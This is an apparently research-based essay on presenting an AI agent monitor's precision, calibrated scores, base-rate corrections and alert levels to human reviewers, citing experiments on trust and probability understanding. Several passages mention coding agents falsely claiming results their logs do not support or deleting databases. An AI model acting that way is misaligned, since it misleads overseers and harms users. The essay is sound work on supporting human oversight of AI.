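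Diagrams help too. With a visual aid, the meta-analytic averages are 26% correct for probabilities and 47% for counts. One of the better results is in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, where people who saw a tree of counts got 60% right, compared with 42% when the counts were in text. Realistic icons don't seem to add anything. Fenwick and colleagues describe experiments in which pictures helped only when they clarified which group was part of which.

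Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 students in Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, to write down their calculations so the researchers could see how they used counts. When given a problem in counts, 49% of the students converted it back into probabilities. Only 9% of those students got the right answer, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. The students chose their own method, so ability might explain part of the gap, but the mathematically stronger students used counts no more often than the rest. The researchers suspect that years of schooling in probabilities lead students to see counts as an illegitimate way to do mathematics.

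The benefit also varies from person to person. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a questionnaire study of 342 college students, found that it went mainly to students already good with numbers.

In nearly all of these experiments, people had to work out the answer themselves. A display can do the division for them, which ought to remove most of the difficulty. The closest evidence is an experiment by Kunzelmann and colleagues, described by Fenwick and colleagues, in which advanced medical students only had to pick the right figure from a diagram that contained all the relevant ones. They succeeded 80% of the time with counts and 70% to 73% with probabilities, which is far better than 24% but still leaves many errors. A screen with a single figure should do better than a diagram with many, but this needs to be tested on reviewers.

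Asking reviewers which version of the track record they prefer is a poor substitute for testing how well they understand each one. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the results correctly when they were given as percentages, and almost 30% did when they were given as counts, yet readers rated the two versions about equally useful.

Training can help much more than a change of format. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a course in which 160 gynaecologists learned to translate probabilities into counts. The share who could work out what a positive mammogram meant rose from 21% to 87%. The method of teaching affects how long the skill lasts. In an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, which Fenwick and colleagues summarise, people who had learned to put probabilities into the formula fell from about 60% correct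 to about 20% within five weeks. Those who had learned to draw up counts kept their high scores. Paying people for correct answers kept the formula group at about 70%, apparently because some of them practised. A company that trains reviewers only once should therefore teach them to use counts.

### What people do with a stated accuracy

Reviewers who understand a figure may still not act on it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied this with a simulated combat identification aid in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Such an aid identifies friendly soldiers by their transponders and labels everyone else "unknown", so an "unknown" could be a friend whose transponder has failed. The aid's reliability varied, and the experimenters told half of the 24 participants how reliable it was. Those participants matched their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability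 better than the others did. This is some of the most direct support for stating a track record, although it comes from a small experiment with an aid much simpler than a learned monitor.

People also judge a system by what they see it do. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments with laypeople, varying both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. They measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often they changed their own prediction to match the model's. Stated and observed accuracy both affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on what people had observed. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also examined the model's confidence in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy generally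 had more influence than confidence on whether people followed the model, especially once they had seen it perform.

Explaining a monitor's accuracy more clearly may not be enough to help reviewers rely on it appropriately. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy...*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) explained a loan-prediction system's accuracy with analogies from more familiar fields. In two experiments, the analogies did not lead people to rely on the system more appropriately. The researchers suggest that participants overestimated their own ability at the task. If so, reviewers would also need to know how often reviewers are right, which few displays show.

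*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examined how expert trivia players use AI teammates when nobody states the AI's accuracy. In its tournaments, 23 players chose AI agents that were identified only by nicknames and ranged in accuracy from 30% to 80%. A team could mute an agent for the rest of a game so that it couldn't answer for them, and the agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they did. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. But 73% of muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight, often after wrong answers had lost the team points. When teams muted an agent too early, they did so almost ten questions too early on average. No comparison group saw accuracy figures, so the tournaments don't show whether stating them would have helped.

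Recent experience is an even worse guide for the company's reviewer. At a precision of 18%, there is a 13% chance that the first ten alerts are all false, after which the reviewer may decide the monitor is useless. There is also about a 5% chance that at least three of the first five are correct, which would make the monitor look far more reliable than it is. Even to learn this much, the reviewer has to investigate each alert properly. A record of 244 alerts is much better evidence than one person's first week, and a display can help by showing the two side by side.

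### Rewriting a poor statement

Suppose the company's alert screen currently carries this line:

> Our monitor detects agent misbehaviour with 90% accuracy.

A better version for the reviewer would be:

> In September 2026, 45 of this monitor's 244 alerts were correct, or about 18 in every 100 (95% interval: 14 to 24). The other 199 were false alarms. An alert was correct if the agent had claimed a result that its log does not support. Two engineers checked every alert. All sessions came from Python projects. We have not tested the monitor on sessions longer than 100,000 tokens.

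The new version replaces the detection rate with precision, because the reader already has an alert and wants to know whether to believe it. It gives both the correct and the false alerts so that nobody has to subtract. It also includes "18 in every 100" because 244 is an awkward number to divide by, and people who prefer percentages will otherwise calculate one themselves, perhaps from the wrong numbers.

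"Misbehaviour" could mean anything from a false report to a deleted database. If the term is defined, the reviewer knows what to look for in the transcript and can tell a false alarm from a different kind of problem.

The record includes the period because precision shifts with the base rate and whenever the company changes the monitor, its threshold or the agent. A reviewer who sees "September 2026" the following spring has reason to ask for a newer figure. A reviewer with a Java project or a very long session can see from the scope that the record may not apply.

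The line about the engineers shows who decided what counted as correct. If the company instead used its reviewers' decisions, which it already has, the reviewers' mistakes would make the monitor look better than it is. Reviewers who confirm 80% of correct alerts and 10% of false ones, as in the earlier example, would confirm about 56 of the 244 alerts, so the display would report a precision of 23%.

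The interval keeps people from reading too much into small changes. If precision is 18% one month and 21% the next, the monitor may not have changed. The interval should be wider if many of the alerts came from the same few projects.

A manager deciding how far to trust silence needs a different statement:

> In September 2026 the monitor left 9,756 sessions unflagged. Engineers read them all and found 5 bad ones (95% interval: 2 to 12). The monitor missed 5 of the month's 50 bad sessions.

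Few companies would read all 9,756 unflagged sessions. If the engineers read a random 1,000 and found no bad ones, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the share of bad sessions at 0.3%, or about 29 missed sessions in the month. With 45 caught, the detection rate could then be as low as 61%. Reporting only "We found no missed sessions" would be true but misleading. The manager could plan better with "We checked 1,000 unflagged sessions and found no bad ones, but there could be up to about 29 in the whole month."

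### Summary labels

The full record is too long for an alert screen, so some developers put it on a separate page in a fixed format. Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed one such format in 2020, the Model Facts label, for clinicians who use machine-learning models. It is modeled on the labels on food and medicines. One page covers what the model does, where and how well its developers validated it, how to use it, and when not to. Model cards serve a similar purpose for machine-learning models in general.

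It is much less clear that readers use such labels. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no evaluation had conclusively shown whether, or for whom, this kind of performance information is useful. The experiments on stated accuracy only partly fill the gap, since they show participants a single figure at the moment of decision. A reviewer with 40 alerts in the queue has to go to another page to find a label. The prenatal study is also a reason to distrust surveys in which readers call a label helpful. A better experiment would include a warning in the label that should change a decision, such as a kind of session the monitor can't handle, and measure whether the decision changes.

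Proposals are still being made without such tests. Yorke suggests a short assurance record for public bodies that would list the intended use, the tested version and configuration, the excluded cases, the results, the review rule, the person responsible and what was not tested. The contents are sensible, but she did not test whether the record works. Existing templates also have gaps. She points out that the British government's transparency template lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models.

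A label is probably most useful as a reference for the people who choose and configure a monitor. The alert should show reviewers the one or two figures they need, with a link to the rest.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this information compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment and other listed purposes. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. These instructions must include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, the information deployers need to interpret the output, and the measures for human oversight.

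Article 14 requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), interpret results correctly, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, as Yorke notes, the deployer must ensure that these people have adequate competence, training, authority and support.

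These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

A monitor for a coding agent is probably not a high-risk system itself, although it could become one if the company also used it to assess its programmers. The duties are more likely to matter where a monitor helps people oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants.

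Even there, the Act does not require anyone to show reviewers the monitor's precision. The provider must declare accuracy and its metrics but, as Yorke observes of the European rules generally, is left to make important choices about measures and thresholds. A provider could correctly declare a detection rate and a false alarm rate, and the overseer could still misjudge how likely a positive result is to be correct, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students did.

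The provider may also lack the information. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on recruitment systems that incorporate another company's general-purpose model. They warn that the provider of such a system may not get the technical details it needs from the model's developer, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system properly. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, also depends on how common bad cases are at each deployer. The provider can supply detection and false alarm rates from its own tests, but the deployer has to measure precision by counting correct and false alerts in its own traffic.

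## Showing confidence in a single case

The 18% precision is an average over 244 alerts, some of which deserve much more attention than others. Suppose again that the scores of good and bad sessions follow two normal curves of equal width. Half of the company's 50 bad sessions then score above the centre of the bad curve, along with only about 4 of the 9,950 good ones. So 25 of the 29 highest-scoring alerts are correct (86%), compared with only 20 of the other 215 (9%). Putting the same 18% on every alert hides this difference. Showing the monitor's score as well may help, depending on what the score means and how people use it.

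### What a score of 0.9 can mean

If a score of 0.9 is a calibrated probability, 90% of the sessions with that score are bad. The only way to confirm the calibration is to take sessions already known to be good or bad, group them by score, and count the bad ones in each group.

More often the score is the raw output of a model. Classifiers and language models produce numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities whether or not they match any frequency. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to pick it out of 24. The language model GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the probability it gave to its choice, taken directly from its output, averaged 97%. A standard correction called temperature scaling flattens such probabilities by a single factor,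 chosen on cases with known answers. It brought the average down to 53%. Calibration corrects the level of a score but can't add information to it, and the rescaled probabilities were no better at separating right choices from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.64 before.

A score may also be a model's verbal guess when asked a question such as "how confident are you?" When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how likely each puzzle piece was to be the right one, its stated confidence in its choice averaged 55%, close to its actual accuracy. But that confidence was a weak guide to which choices were right, with an AUROC of 0.65. On the early puzzles, where the model was right 36% of the time, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. When the researchers filled the board with pieces similar to the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% as the model chose look-alikes, but its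 stated uncertainty hardly changed. A monitor that has to tell cheating from honest failure also faces cases that look alike, so its stated confidence may be least useful where a reviewer most needs it. This is an inference from a puzzle study that did not involve monitoring an agent.

Finally, 0.9 may be a rating of severity, meaning how much damage the behaviour would do if it were real. A session in which an agent may have deleted a customer's database could rate 0.9 for severity even if there is only a 5% chance that the deletion happened. If the monitor is prompted for "a rating from 0 to 1 of how concerning this session is", its answer mixes severity and likelihood, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Transluce's rubric avoids this by recording severity separately. A display should also show the two separately, because a reviewer may reasonably investigate an unlikely database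 deletion but not an unlikely broken build.

### The base-rate trap

A calibrated score stops being calibrated when the base rate changes, and test sets for monitors often contain far more bad cases than real traffic. Suppose the company calibrates its monitor on a test set of 10,000 bad sessions and 10,000 good ones. Of these, 1,000 score 90%, and 900 of them are bad, so the score is calibrated on the test set.

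A score of 90% went to 9% of the bad sessions and 1% of the good ones. At those rates, the company's real stream of 50 bad sessions and 9,950 good ones would have 4.5 bad sessions and 99.5 good ones with that score. Only about 4% of those 104 sessions would be bad.

The same correction is quick in odds. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The test set started from odds of 1 to 1, so the evidence in the transcript must have multiplied the odds by 9. The stream starts from odds of 1 to 199, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 199, which is 4.3%. In general,

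corrected odds = odds from the score × (starting odds in use / starting odds in the test)

| Score on the half-bad test set | Odds in the test set | Odds in the company's stream | Share bad in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 199 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99 to 199 | 33% |
| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 199 to 199 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 999 to 199 | 83% |

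Nearly all the differences that matter to the reviewer fall between 99% and 100% on this scale. Under the two-curve assumption, the company's 29 best alerts all score above 99.6%. A display that rounds to whole numbers would show them as 100%, only one point above alerts at 99%, which are wrong two times in three.

This error could happen in practice. A monitor calibrated on MALT's reviewed transcripts, 62% of which are bad, would be further off than the one in the table. A transcript it scored at 90% would have only about a 2.7% chance of being bad in the company's stream.

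The correction assumes that bad sessions get the same spread of scores in the stream as in the test, and that good sessions do too. If the testers planted unusually blatant cheating, high scores will be rarer among real bad sessions and the corrected figure will be too high. If they filled the good half of the test with honest failures that look like cheating, high scores will be rarer among real good sessions and the figure will be too low. The correction also needs the base rate, which the company knows only roughly. A score of 90% corresponds to 2.2% at a base rate of 0.25%, and to 8.3% at a base rate of 1%. The corrected figure is good enough to prevent a gross mistake, but the company should replace it with a count of real alerts as soon as it has one.

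Software should do this arithmetic before the reviewer sees anything. Most of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students got such problems wrong, and a reviewer who sees "90%" has even less reason to suspect that a calculation is missing.

### What people do with displayed confidence

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an early experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base flight simulator. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw continually updated information about its confidence, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response didn't work.

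That last finding affects how far the result applies to alert review. A pilot who chooses the wrong response to ice can see that the aircraft isn't recovering and try something else while the confidence display is still running, but a reviewer who dismisses an alert usually moves on to the next one without ever learning whether the dismissal was a mistake.

Other studies with aids of this kind also tend to favour showing reliability. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* reviews many of them, including one on a memory aid that helped people more when it displayed its uncertainty. But people can overlook a visible indicator. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants looked for potholes with a drone that could also inspect the road automatically. In simulated bad weather, a reliability indicator showed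 a large drop in the automatic system's performance. Participants who had only this indicator kept using the automatic inspection as much as before, although they would have done better inspecting the road themselves. Those who also got a prompt to reconsider their trust were better at telling potholes from clear road in the bad weather, though their accuracy did not differ significantly.

People also use displayed probabilities less fully than they could. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, participants used a tool that displayed probabilities to judge the risk of hazardous weather along a flight path. On a scale from 0 (no better than without the tool) to 1 (perfect), their judgments scored 0.41 with a highly accurate tool and 0.07 with one whose accuracy was closer to that of present-day forecasts. The participants' own probabilities were still much less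 well calibrated than the tool's.

Showing confidence does not guarantee better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people accepted an AI system's recommendations more readily when it displayed high confidence, as intended, but their decisions did not improve. Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to people and the system lacking complementary skills, since people also found the system's low-confidence cases hard. A low confidence score helps a reviewer only if they can find something in the transcript that the monitor missed.

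Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with newer models in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people puzzles and an AI system's answers, 60% of which were correct, and showed some participants the system's probability for each possible answer. On visual puzzles, with 20 people in each group, those who saw probabilities got 60.5% right and the other groups with AI help got at least 53.5%, a difference well within what chance could produce. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right and those who saw only the answer got 48.5%. With groups this small, the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit.

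The visual puzzles do suggest that participants left information unused. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of the group that saw probabilities. The rule adopted the system's answer when the system's top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, though that figure is probably somewhat too high because they devised the rule after the experiment. Participants rated the probabilities as clearer than either kind of explanation on these puzzles, which is another reason not to rely on what people say about a display.

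### When confidence points the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of matching and misleading confidence labels. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right on ten of them. The advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high confidence on right answers or low confidence on wrong ones. On seven the label was misleading, with high confidence on wrong answers or low confidence on right ones. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with a matching label, and by 2 after advice with a misleading one.

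These figures overstate what good calibration can achieve. The researchers called a label calibrated if it fitted that particular answer, but a monitor with calibrated scores still gives high scores to some good sessions. One in ten of the sessions it scores at 90% is good, and this definition would count each of those scores as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore compares labels made with knowledge of the answer against labels that are nearly always backwards, and a real monitor falls somewhere in between. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

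The experiment does show how strongly people follow the label. For participants whose first answer was wrong and who then received correct advice, the researchers used an index on which 1 means that people rejected the advice as often as they took it, and higher values mean more rejection. The index was 0.53 when the advice was marked "high confidence" and 5.96 when it was marked "low confidence". Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when confidence was miscalibrated, because they resisted that advice more. A simpler reading of the same numbers is that people rejected correct advice with a misleading label because that label was "low confidence".

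### Whether reviewers can learn to correct a score

If people could learn from experience that a monitor's 90% really means 4%, the display would matter less. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this kind of learning with 200 participants and 50 trials each. Participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, then the AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the system was right and immediately found out whether it was. The colours were equally common, so only the system's confidence could help participants judge its answer. The system was right half the time in every group, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy varied across groups.

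| Confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated or deflated confidence ended up doing as well as those who saw standard confidence. Reversed confidence, where a high number meant the system was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. By the end, 44% of that group had not really learned the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

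Li and Steyvers describe what participants learned with a formula in log-odds. If c is the displayed confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks the system is to be right, then

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is a person's general trust in the system, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Participants started with b at about 0.6, so they read a displayed 50% as about 65%.

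The base-rate correction has this form, with w = 1 and b = −ln 199, or about −5.3. A reviewer could in principle learn it in the same way, but the correction is much larger than in the experiment, where inflated confidence was off by only 1 unit of log-odds. Li and Steyvers also made the task easy to learn. The confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly, and participants received the right answer within seconds. A reviewer's feedback is far worse, because they have to work through a transcript to get an answer and may still be unsure of it.

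A reviewer would probably learn quickly that most alerts scored 90% are false, since about 48 of every 50 would be. The more likely mistake is to conclude that all high scores are meaningless. A reviewer who has seen 50 alerts at 90% and only a handful at 99.9% could easily miss that alerts at 99.9% are right 83% of the time.

### Confident accusations

An alert is a kind of accusation, and one experiment appears to show that people resist an accusation more when it is made with more confidence. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether written statements about events such as a car accident or an operation were true or deceptive. Half of the 406 statements in the pool contained lies. Each of the 373 participants who remained after exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks, judged ten statements.

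Participants saw each statement with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector. Some were told that the detector was 54% accurate and the rest that it was 89% accurate, and its verdicts were right about that often. Each verdict was a position on a slider from 0 (certainly deceptive) to 100 (certainly truthful). The position also showed the detector's confidence, in five bands from "indecisive" near the middle to "very confident" at the ends. Participants answered on an identical slider that started in the middle, and the main measure was the distance between their answer and the detector's.

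Participants moved further from an accurate detector when it was confident, although the researchers had expected them to stay closer. When the 89% detector made an indecisive accusation, participants' judgements were 8 points closer to "truthful" than the detector's, and when it was very confident they were 26 points closer. With the 54% detector, the gap grew from 6 to 40 points. Participants departed less from verdicts of "truthful", by 15 points from the 89% detector at its most confident and by 23 from the 54% one. Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people may overrate their own ability to spot lies, and participants who thought they were better at it than the detector departed further from its verdicts. The other is that people tend to assume honesty and may hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation does harm.

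The response scale explains much of the pattern, even if people have no aversion to confidence. A very confident accusation sits at about 5 on the slider, with almost no room below it and 95 points above. Someone who ignored the detector and left every answer at 50 would differ from its accusations by 5 points when it was indecisive and by 45 when it was very confident. The gap between a person's answer and the detector's grows with the detector's confidence for anyone who doesn't fully follow it.

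A better test is where people's answers ended up. Adding the average departure to the middle of each confidence band gives an approximate final rating:

| Detector's accusation | Detector's rating | People's final rating, 89% detector | People's final rating, 54% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| Poorly confident | 35.5 | 47 | 51 |
| Moderately confident | 25.5 | 40 | 47 |
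| Confident | 15.5 | 41 | 43 |
| Very confident | 5 | 31 | 45 |

The more confidently the detector accused someone of lying, the more inclined people were to see a lie. When the accurate detector's rating fell by 40 points, people's own ratings fell by about 21. With the poor detector, they fell by about 6, which is sensible given that it was barely better than chance. "Discounted" describes this response better than "reject", the word used in the paper's title.

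The extra resistance to accusations may also be smaller than it seems. Suppose someone's own rating of every statement is 62, slightly on the side of truth, and they always answer halfway between that and the 89% detector's score. Their answers would differ from its very confident accusations by 28.5 points (the observed difference was 26.4), from its indecisive scores by 8.5 (observed 7.9), and from its very confident verdicts of "truthful" by 16.5 (observed 15.1). The 62 was chosen to fit the results, so this doesn't prove that people average in this way. But a slight tendency to believe people, combined with averaging, reproduces the main results for the accurate detector without any special reaction to confidence.

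People trusted the good detector too little. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.76, while the detector alone had 0.90. The researchers assigned its confidence at random, so it was right 89% of the time whether it was indecisive or very confident. A participant who knew this would have treated every accusation as 89% likely to be correct. Participants' ratings were closest to that after very confident accusations. They were furthest off after indecisive ones, which participants took at face value, giving an average rating of 53, or no opinion.

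The experiment is mainly a reason not to display a monitor's confidence when it is unrelated to accuracy. It gives little reason to understate high scores so that reviewers accept them. The participants were also laypeople with nothing at stake who were judging other people, and a reviewer may be less reluctant to accuse a coding agent.

### Percentages, words and ranges

Fregosi and colleagues used words instead of percentages because people interpret percentages differently. As evidence, they point out that 75% counted as high confidence in one study and medium in another. But that is at least as much an argument against words, because a reader who saw only "high confidence" couldn't tell which study's definition applied.

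The best-known evidence on such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its terms fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" one of at most 10%. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public interprets sentences from IPCC reports. Readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90% and "very unlikely" much more than 10%. Their interpretations also varied widely, partly with their views on climate change. Putting the numerical range next to the term in each sentence brought interpretations closer to the official meanings, and the combination also did better in a later study in 24 countries.

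Most alerts are also hard to describe in words. On the IPCC's scale, an alert with a 4% chance of being correct is "very unlikely" to be correct. That label is accurate but may lead the reviewer to close the alert, even though the session is about nine times as likely to be bad as an average one. "Nine times the usual risk" is just as accurate but sounds like an emergency. A count such as "about 4 in 100 sessions with this score are bad" avoids both impressions, and is consistent with the evidence for using counts to state the track record. Rounding also needs care. Li and Steyvers rounded confidence to the nearest 10%, which was fine for their task but would turn 4% into zero.

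Words can also express doubt without a scale, as in "I'm not sure this is the right piece". Poelitz and colleagues had 210 people read recorded exchanges from their puzzle and decide whether to accept the AI model's choice of piece. All the participants compared here saw an accurate description of the chosen piece. When the exchanges expressed no doubt, participants accepted 57% of the wrong choices and 79% of the right ones. For one group, the researchers used their knowledge of the answers to add doubt to about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones. This group accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

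Another group saw the same wording wherever the model's own stated uncertainty was high. This group accepted 50% of the wrong choices and only 60% of the right ones. Of the 42 choices marked as doubtful, 13 were right, and people often rejected those. People may also have been more willing to accept wrong choices that weren't marked. Acceptance of those rose from 56% to 62%, although a difference that small could be chance. The effect of a phrase therefore depends almost entirely on whether it appears in the right places, which requires a signal that separates right choices from wrong ones.

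Unlike a single percentage or a word, a range shows how precisely the figure is known. If 25 of the company's 29 highest-scoring alerts were correct, the 95% interval for their precision is 69% to 95%. For the other 215, with 20 correct, it is 6% to 14%. These intervals are far apart, so the company can be confident that the top group's precision is higher, even without knowing its exact value. But a reviewer could take "69% to 95%" to describe the session itself. None of the experiments described here showed people a range for a single case, so a company that wants to use one should test it first.

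### Whether to show a number that nobody has checked

The argument for withholding an unchecked score is that people believe it. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment assumed from the start that higher confidence meant higher accuracy, and those in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment rejected good advice because of a label. A raw 0.9 from the company's monitor could correspond to a 4% probability, or to something else if it is a severity rating. A caution such as "not calibrated" is unlikely to fix this, because it gives the reviewer no other estimate to use in place of 90%.

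An uncalibrated score can still rank cases well. A monitor's scores can all be far too high and yet put most of the bad sessions at the top. Hiding the scores from reviewers removes the false precision, but it also removes this ranking information. In the company's example that would be a serious loss, because 25 of the 45 correct alerts are among the 29 with the highest scores. People can also learn to adjust for a score that is consistently too high, as long as they get feedback and the error isn't too large.

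The company can show reviewers how alerts rank without showing the scores. It can put the highest-scoring alerts first in the queue, or tell the reviewer that an alert scored higher than 90% of last month's. Both methods convey rank accurately whatever the score means, although the order of the queue will also affect how carefully people read the alerts at the bottom. The people who set the threshold still need the raw scores and can see them elsewhere.

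A percentage should wait until there are enough reviewed alerts to support it. After one month the company has 244, which is enough for a rough figure for each of a few groups of scores. It should decide on the groups before counting, because boundaries drawn around a lucky run of correct alerts would make the top group look better than it is. The alert could then replace "Confidence: 99.7%" with:

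> In September 2026, 25 of the 29 alerts with scores as high as this one were correct (95% interval: 69% to 95%).

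## Alert levels, thresholds and colours

If the company counts correct alerts separately for high and low scores, it can also use those counts to define alert levels, which replace a single kind of alert with a few named or coloured categories. Levels are easy to add to a screen, but their usefulness depends on where the thresholds lie, how reviewers respond to each level, and what reviewers think the colours mean.

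### What a second level restores

The earlier figure of 25 correct alerts among the top 29 came from assuming that scores follow two normal curves. Real scores may separate good and bad sessions less neatly. Suppose instead that the company adds a second threshold at 0.90 and its 244 alerts divide like this:

| Level | Correct | False | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.90 and above) | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
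| Low (0.70 to just under 0.90) | 15 | 179 | 194 | 8% |
| Both together | 45 | 199 | 244 | 18% |

A display with one alert level shows the reviewer 18% for every alert, which is less than a third of the true figure for the high group and more than twice the true figure for the low group.

The difference can change what is worth reading. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to read a session, and catching a bad one saves an hour of repairs. Reading pays for itself if

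precision > cost of reading / saving per bad session = 10 / 60 = 17%

At 18%, reading every alert is just about worthwhile, since the reviewer spends 41 hours and saves 45. But the high alerts take 8 hours to read and save 30, while the low alerts take 32 hours and save only 15. The company would be better off leaving the low alerts unread, which nobody could see if all alerts had the same level.

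If a bad session took five hours to repair, the break-even precision would fall to about 3% and alerts at both levels would be worth reading. The levels would then only help reviewers decide which alerts to read first. A reviewer with time for 50 sessions would find about 9 bad ones by picking alerts at random and 30 by starting with the high level.

More levels would preserve more of the information in the score, but the company needs enough alerts in each level to estimate its precision. The 95% interval for precision is already 46% to 72% at the high level, and it is 5% to 12% at the low level. If the company split its 50 high alerts into five levels of ten, a level with 6 correct alerts would have an interval of 31% to 83%.

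The meaning of an alert level also changes with the base rate. On a stream with 5% bad sessions, the same two thresholds would give a precision of 94% for high alerts and 47% for low ones. A low alert there would be almost as reliable as a high alert in the original stream, so a company that uses the same colours for both streams needs a separate count for each stream.

### How people respond to alarms that are often false

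In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding mental and motor task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so took an all-or-none approach.

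Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and considers both kinds of error equally bad. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. A person who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If the company's reviewer had no time to read transcripts and blocked a random 18% of flagged sessions, they would block about 8 bad sessions and 37 good ones, and let the other 37 flagged bad sessions through.

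People are less likely to match their response rate to an alarm's precision when the alarm is very reliable or very unreliable. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey cite an experiment in which the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as precision rose from 50% to 90%. Below a precision of 40%, many more people ignored nearly all alarms. The company's alerts have a precision of only 18%, but its reviewers can open the transcript, which makes them less likely to ignore alerts.

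False alarms can also affect what people do when there is no alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge and reporting when its reading left a safe range. Each student did 80 scored trials, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that gave spoken alerts, and the experimenters told them whether it was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

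| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Participants' d′ | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Both faulty aids were right on 60% of trials, but the one with false alarms did more harm. People who used it were worse at detecting failures than people with no aid, and took more than twice as long to report them. Even on trials where it correctly gave no alarm, they kept the target less steady than people with a perfect aid. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until it gave an alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may lower people's trust in the whole aid. A reviewer who is tired of false alerts might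 similarly start to doubt the monitor when it gives no alert, although it is right in 99.95% of those cases.

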